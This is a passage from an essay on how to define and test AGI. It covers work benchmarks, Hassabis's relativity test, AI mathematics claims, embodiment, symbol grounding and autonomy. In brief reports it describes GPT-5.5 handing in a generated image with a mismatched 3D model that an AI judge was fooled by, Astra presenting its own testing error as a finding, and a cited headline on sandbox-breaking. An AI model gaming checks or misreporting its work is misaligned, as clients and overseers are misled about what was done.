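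The difference lies mostly in the tasks. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and each task includes the information needed to complete it. The Remote Labor Index contains much more design, video, audio and architecture work. One of its projects, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, took the freelancer 60 hours.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fast since then. The best score was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025 and 15.8% by July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise may come from better harnesses, which by July included a second agent that criticised the work before submission. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the scores of Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and Astra (20.8%). Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch report on the ranking,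 quotes the Center's estimate that the score doubles every three months and notes that the doubling has to stop because a score can't exceed 100%.

Human level on this scale is not 100% either. If two equally good freelancers did all the projects and judges compared their work, each would match or beat the other in about half the cases, plus half of any ties. So 41.3% may be closer to the level of a working professional than it looks. The projects also cover 23 fields, which no single freelancer could do. Somebody who can draw a correct floor plan usually can't also arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for a list of instruments. Fable's breadth is extraordinary by the standard of an individual person.

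The index also shows that real work is hard to game only if someone competent inspects it, and that inspection is itself expensive work. One client wanted a realistic image of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A person who opened the 3D model could see the mismatch. But when the Center built an AI judge and tried it on new models, the AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges accepted 6.3%.

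All three benchmarks leave out a large part of most jobs. On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the system gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. Clients don't change their requirements midway, and no project lasts for months. AutomationBench is messier because an agent has to navigate several programs. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes an independent version with 657 tasks, in which an objective counts only if the agent broke none of the rules. But the companies and customers are simulated, and a fixed check of the records can't measure the tact of an email to an angry customer.

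To get closer to a real job, the research group Epoch AI gave models its own employees' tasks, such as planning a study or designing a graphic. Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements for a human employee. They still count every task as failed because an editor would have sent the work back. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer and older models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard.

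These failures show that a model can satisfy many freelance clients and still be unable to replace an employee. They do not show that the models lack general intelligence, because most people would not meet Epoch's standard either. Success at paid work is more informative about general intelligence than failure. A single system that did most jobs well would almost certainly have broad competence, but a system can fail in the market because of its price, the law or customers' preference for dealing with humans.

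### Ten tasks with a bar of eight

The other demand is for exceptional achievements. Some of these are among the ten tasks in a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The list below sorts the tasks by how many people can do them, an ordering that is not part of the bet.

| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Most adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the characters' motives; do much the same for a new novel; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours; write short biographies without inventing facts |
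| Trained specialists | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description; turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |
| Very few people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |

A system must succeed at eight of the ten tasks to pass, so it needs at least one of the three in the bottom row. An ordinary adult would score about four, and a lawyer who also programs might reach six. Most Nobel laureates would fail too, since few of them can write a legal brief or a good screenplay.

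A pass would still be impressive, since a system that succeeded at eight such different tasks would be hard to dismiss as a specialist. But a low score is weak evidence against general intelligence, because nearly every human would get one too. The tasks in the top row are the most useful for deciding whether a system lacks something that people have, because ordinary people can do them.

### Could a machine have found general relativity?

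Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by a certain date, such as 1911, could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curving of space and time.

The test has some strengths. The system could not have read the answer, so it could not succeed by memorisation. We know the available evidence was enough because Einstein used it to develop general relativity. The system could also check its theory against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

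The test would be difficult to carry out. Astra and Fable have read countless explanations of relativity, so developers would have to train a new model, and the result would reflect their training methods more than Astra's abilities. They would have far less text to train it on, since most of what people have written is more recent than the theory. A later preface to an old physics book could reveal the answer, and so could the question itself. A request for a theory that links gravity to geometry already contains much of Einstein's idea, while a request for "something important about physics" might lead to a different good theory that the judges were not expecting. The rules would also have to allow for help and time, since Einstein needed about eight years and got the mathematics he lacked from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

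The equal-treatment test is a bigger problem for requiring landmark discoveries. Max Planck and Hendrik Lorentz were among the best physicists of Einstein's time and could read the same journals he did, but neither discovered general relativity. Nobody thinks they lacked general intelligence. Chen and colleagues leave revolutionary breakthroughs out of their standard for this reason.

Hassabis could answer that an AGI should match what the human brain can do at its best, not what a typical person does. Einstein's discovery shows one thing a human brain can do. This position is consistent, and it suits someone who wants AI to make scientific breakthroughs. But it combines the best abilities of many people into one standard that none of them met. Einstein, for example, could not have written Mozart's operas. If AGI means matching humanity's best in everything, no human has the general intelligence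 it requires, and the term "AGI" means something close to superintelligence.

An account based on adaptation still has good reason to make the weaker demand that a general intelligence form ideas nobody has given it and then look for evidence. People do this constantly, as when they guess why the car is making a noise or which neighbour is taking the newspaper, and then check. Einstein did the same kind of thing at a higher level.

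### The mathematics claims of autumn 2026

OpenAI's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem is the most prominent recent candidate for a landmark discovery by a machine. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

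On 10 September, the AGI Society described the proof as still awaiting independent scrutiny. Astra's part was to formalise it, which means rewriting it in a language that lets a program check every step. This is much stronger evidence than one AI's opinion of another's work, because the program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. A small mistake in a definition could turn it into an easier problem, and the program would accept a proof of that too. The Clay Institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before the autumn of 2028.

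Anthropic has made smaller claims in physics. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity. The first extends a 1983 result, which showed that black holes form abruptly when certain large theoretical universes heat up. Physicists began the calculation for very small universes in 2003 but gave up because it was too laborious. Anthropic says that Fable finished it largely on its own and found that the change is abrupt there too. In the second problem, Fable found the exact limit of a technique that physicists had used for more than 15 years to rule out theories.

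If these results hold up, they are good evidence against the claim that such models only repeat what they have read, since nobody had written down the answers. They would also be evidence of long, accurate reasoning, which matters for reliability. In each case, though, people had chosen the problem long before and knew roughly what a solution would look like. Einstein, by contrast, had to work out what was wrong with Newton's theory and what kind of theory should replace it.

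A discovery also shows depth in one field rather than breadth. In 1976, a computer completed the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The program worked through well over a thousand cases that no person could have checked by hand, and it could do nothing else. The new models are far more flexible, but the evidence for that comes from tasks other than their discoveries. Fable 5.2 finished a calculation that physicists had abandoned, but it also kept adding to Mollick's research paper when it should have stopped.

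## A body and goals of one's own

Some critics think that a general intelligence needs a body, goals of its own, or both. They would not call a system like Fable generally intelligent, because it finished its calculation about black holes without using a body and on a problem that physicists had chosen.

### Three claims about bodies

People who say that an AGI needs a body may be making any of three claims:

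- **A body is part of intelligence.** A system without one would not be intelligent, whatever it could do.
- **Concepts come from bodies.** A system has to see, touch and handle things before its words can mean anything to it.
- **Physical tasks are human tasks.** People can tie shoelaces and carry trays, so a system that can't do such things falls short of what people can do.

Chen and colleagues respond mostly to the claim that intelligence requires a body. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Their real-life example is Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

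The alien is the best of these examples. If radio messages from space contained good jokes and solutions to open problems in mathematics, we would credit the sender with intelligence before asking whether it had a body. Learning that it had none would surprise us but give us no reason to change our minds.

Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, objects that Hawking was an embodied human being who acted on his own initiative, with technical help, for most of his adult life. Hawking also grew up with a healthy body, since doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease when he was 21. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of nearly all movement, but not that it could develop without a body. The brain in the vat wouldn't show that either if it came from an adult.

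Conner also thinks that Chen and colleagues attack a claim that few experts make. He knows of no serious expert who thinks intelligence requires a human body, and many call molluscs intelligent. As he understands them, they require that a system get feedback from its environment and adapt to it. This requirement follows from the adaptation view, and a system can meet it without limbs. A coding agent, for example, gets feedback when it runs a program and reads the error message, and it changes the code in response.

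Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a body. In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, but they include simulated bodies that have physical limits and both sense and affect their surroundings. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as presence in physical space and deny that intelligence needs it. A character in a realistic simulation counts as embodied for Fellous and colleagues but not for Ma and Narayanan, so the two groups disagree less than they appear to.

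Fellous and colleagues point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that every human who ever learned a language had a body, and asks how anyone could act out verbs such as "kick" and "swallow" without one. But all these agents are also made of living cells, so the same reasoning would make cells a requirement. And people understand the verb "hibernate" without being able to do it.

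### Can words have meaning without a body?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic argument that concepts come from bodies. He imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every sign she looks up is defined by more signs, so she never reaches anything she can see or touch. Harnad adds that all of Chinese literature would not help her. An LLM that learns only from text is in much the same position.

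He proposes a way out that starts from the senses:

1. A learner sees many horses and forms internal images that let her tell them apart.
2. Feedback about which animals people call horses teaches her which features distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else.
3. "Horse" becomes her name for that category, and "stripes" gets its meaning in the same way.
4. Somebody tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and she can recognise the first zebra she sees.

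Only a small part of a vocabulary has to get its meaning from the senses. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, reports that about 1,000 well-chosen words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But those 1,000 need some source of meaning besides words, and he thinks an LLM has none. An LLM's explanations can still teach people, as a dictionary can, because readers already know what enough of the words stand for.

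Harnad builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. In principle, he could carry out every step of a chatbot's program by following rules like these. Harnad thinks the objection would not apply to a robot, because working through the robot's rules on paper would not put the man in contact with the things the robot sees and handles.

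People born blind seem to be counterexamples, because they know a lot about things they have never seen. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites a study in which blind and sighted adults gave almost identical judgments of the similarity in meaning between words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". In another study, blind adults' brains responded differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to an abstract word such as "freedom". According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, people born blind also learn consistent colour associations from language. They agree with sighted people more about bananas and stop signs than about objects whose colour has no function.

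Harnad answers in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, that blind people can learn from what sighted people tell them because their own experience has given meaning to enough of their words. He says the same of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two. These cases don't refute him, because they show that a person can do without sight, or even without both sight and hearing, but not that she could do without all her senses.

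Some people's movement is severely limited from birth. In 1962, the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who understood English although a motor impairment had always prevented him from speaking. The boy could see, hear and touch. Nobody has studied a person who had no senses and no movement from birth, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out what such a person understood.

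### Does an LLM have any grounded words?

Many current models learn from images as well as text. This resembles Harnad's 1990 proposal, in which a neural network would learn from feedback which images go with which names. He set motor skills aside there, though he considered them just as important. Bakshi reports Harnad's later objection that training on images only replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image dictionary, because the model receives the images as statistics too. But a robot's camera also turns light into numbers, so this objection doesn't explain why a robot would do better. Harnad's stronger requirement is that a system must be able to recognise and handle the things its words refer to.

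Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reject this requirement. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and hold that the one that matters is reference, the connection between a word and what it stands for. They think some LLMs have this connection, especially those trained on people's ratings of their answers. If raters mark down false answers about bears, for instance, facts about bears have helped shape the model. On this view, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Harnad replies that such indirect influence is not enough. The two sides disagree about what grounding is, and testing an LLM's answers could not settle that.

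*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that people supply whatever grounding an LLM has. This is plausible for a model that only reads, but less plausible for one that checks a thermometer or runs a program to see whether it crashes. An agent that works on a computer meets Harnad's requirement for a few words, such as "file" and "delete", because it can recognise, open and delete files.

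Ma and Narayanan think that such contact is enough. They argue that intelligence requires a world that has consistent rules and responds to the agent's actions, but that this world can be digital. They imagine a language model that earns money online by fixing code and selling small programs. It learns from its sales which methods work, and a human helper follows its instructions when a website requires proof of identity. Fable's untested business plan for Mollick was a step towards this.

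An agent whose experience is of files would have difficulty learning what a word like "horse" means. A set of 1,000 words that could define the rest would presumably have to include some for shapes, materials and living things, and experience with files doesn't teach what those words mean. The agent might therefore understand what it says about software but not what it says about farming.

This matters only to people who think a general intelligence's words must mean something to it. Harnad wrote in 1990 that grounding is a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. He saw no reason to demand grounding if ungrounded symbols could produce all the intelligent performance AI researchers wanted, though he expected it to help with robotics and machine vision. People who define general intelligence by competence can therefore leave the question of grounding open.

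### Do physical tasks count?

Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human tasks but then leave out the bodily ones. He applied the same objection to their radio alien, writing that it might be intelligent but would not have AGI by their definition, because it lacks motor control, which he counts among humans' core cognitive abilities.

Chen and colleagues could answer Story by using the Hawking example differently. Hawking could not do most physical tasks, yet nobody concluded that he lacked general intelligence, so requiring such tasks for general intelligence fails the equal-treatment test. Johnson mentions another example from Chen and colleagues, the octopus, which can control each of its eight arms independently. People can't, and nobody considers people less intelligent for that.

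But physical tasks also require knowledge, and a system that lacks this knowledge has a cognitive gap. A cook with both arms in plaster can still tell a helper that the pan is too hot or that the onions need another minute. If a machine with a camera couldn't do this, its lack of hands wouldn't explain the failure. Wozniak's coffee test measures both knowledge and physical skill. It would be a fairer test of intelligence if the machine could tell a person what to do instead of making the coffee itself.

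Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that cognitive intelligence is this separate from physical intelligence. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four fallacies in AI research. She cites evidence that the brain systems for thinking are closely linked to those for perceiving and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas in physical terms, as when they describe affection as warmth. If she is right, a definition of AGI that excludes the body may miss part of how people think.

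But her evidence is about people, and it is unclear how much their thinking depends on these links. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* explains that when people read about an action, the parts of the brain that control movement become active. This activity could be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or only a by-product. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born without arms or with very short ones. The participants recognised and predicted other people's hand movements as well as anyone else did, although they had never made such movements. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that people born blind acquire knowledge of objects and events that strongly resembles sighted people's.

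Tests of machines also suggest that a system can learn some basic physics without a body. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested a model that had learned by predicting the hidden parts of ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one of which contained an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The model's predictions were further off for the impossible events, much as babies stare longer at them. Even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance, while the LLMs in the study did little better than guessing.

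Later that year, many of the same researchers released IntPhys 2, a test with more complex scenes. People were almost always right, but most models performed at about chance. Those models are much older than Astra and Fable, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. The success on the easier clips is more informative, because a single system that learned from video that objects don't simply vanish shows that this knowledge doesn't require a body.

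Ma and Narayanan accept that learning physical intuition without a body would be extremely inefficient, and that a body may in practice be necessary for acquiring it. They don't think intelligence requires physical intuition, however, since an agent that operates entirely in a digital world could master that world without it. That may be true of intelligence in their sense, but a system that knew nothing about falling objects would fail at many problems that people can solve at a desk, such as judging whether a shelf will hold.

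### Acting without a prompt

"Autonomy" can mean that a system starts acting without a prompt, that it pursues a given goal over a long time, or that it forms new goals. The autonomy in OpenAI's charter is mostly the ability to pursue a given goal.

Chen and colleagues concede that current LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that coding agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. They argue that a system can be intelligent without doing either. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not for intelligence.

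The oracle is a convincing example of general intelligence that depends on prompts, and some people have been rather like it. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who could spend hours doing nothing, without being bored, but thought and acted almost normally when prompted. It would be absurd to say that they lost their general intelligence whenever they were alone.

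Prompting is also easy to automate. A harness can prompt a model every hour to check whether anything needs doing. The agents of 2026 could work for days after a single instruction, so how often they need a prompt depends largely on how people set them up.

### Pursuing a given goal

The definitions based on adaptation give more support to requiring persistence. An oracle fits Legg and Hutter's model if its answers count as actions, but it would do badly at tasks that take many connected steps unless it could keep track of the steps. The competence view leads to a similar requirement because it also has to cover long projects.

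Persistence alone is not enough, however. The agents that built Mollick's virtual worlds kept working for days, but the rulebook they wrote did little to improve the worlds. A test that measured only how long the agents worked would not have shown this.

### Forming new goals

In reply to the oracle argument, Conner says it is plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue them adaptively. The oracle is not a counterexample, because it may be intelligent without being generally intelligent. He objects that Chen and colleagues use examples of intelligence to support a claim about general intelligence.

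His proposal is right about one kind of new goal, the intermediate goal that serves an existing one. If the gas fails while a cook is preparing a wedding dinner, she has to plan a cold menu. Nobody gave her that goal, but it lets her still serve the dinner. No employer can list every such change in advance, so a system that couldn't form intermediate goals would fail at most unfamiliar tasks.

It is harder to show that a general intelligence must choose its ultimate goals. Legg and Hutter's agent receives its reward from outside, so it can choose its methods but not what counts as success. Although people's rewards arise in their own bodies, nobody chooses to find sugar pleasant or burns painful. If we treat these signals from the body as part of the environment, the model describes people fairly well.

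Ma and Narayanan call the ability to create new goals autonomously a human property, not part of intelligence. They write that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They also list motivation among the four properties that make an agent intelligent, so they must count working towards someone else's goal as motivation.

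Conner also concludes that, if his proposal is right, LLMs cannot attain general intelligence even in principle. That doesn't follow, because his argument rests on what LLMs lack now, and a harness that lets a model write and revise its own task list already supplies part of what is missing.

The agents of 2026 form intermediate goals all the time. For example, Fable decided on its own to read local governments' agendas when it planned Mollick's business. The rulebook was also the agents' own idea, so the new goals they form aren't always good.

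There is much less evidence that they choose ultimate goals. A commenter at Daily Nous warns that a chatbot that writes "Free me!" has only produced the kind of sentence that people write and has not adopted a goal. A system that kept returning to the same unrequested project during unrelated tasks would be better evidence, though even that might be a habit from training.

Bakshi requires a general intelligence to have its own goals, but a monk who has vowed obedience may let his abbot choose all his work and be no less intelligent for it. A sensible monk would still notice if an order no longer served the abbot's purpose, and would say so. A general intelligence has to do the same if it is expected to handle open-ended work, and the agents with the rulebook failed to.
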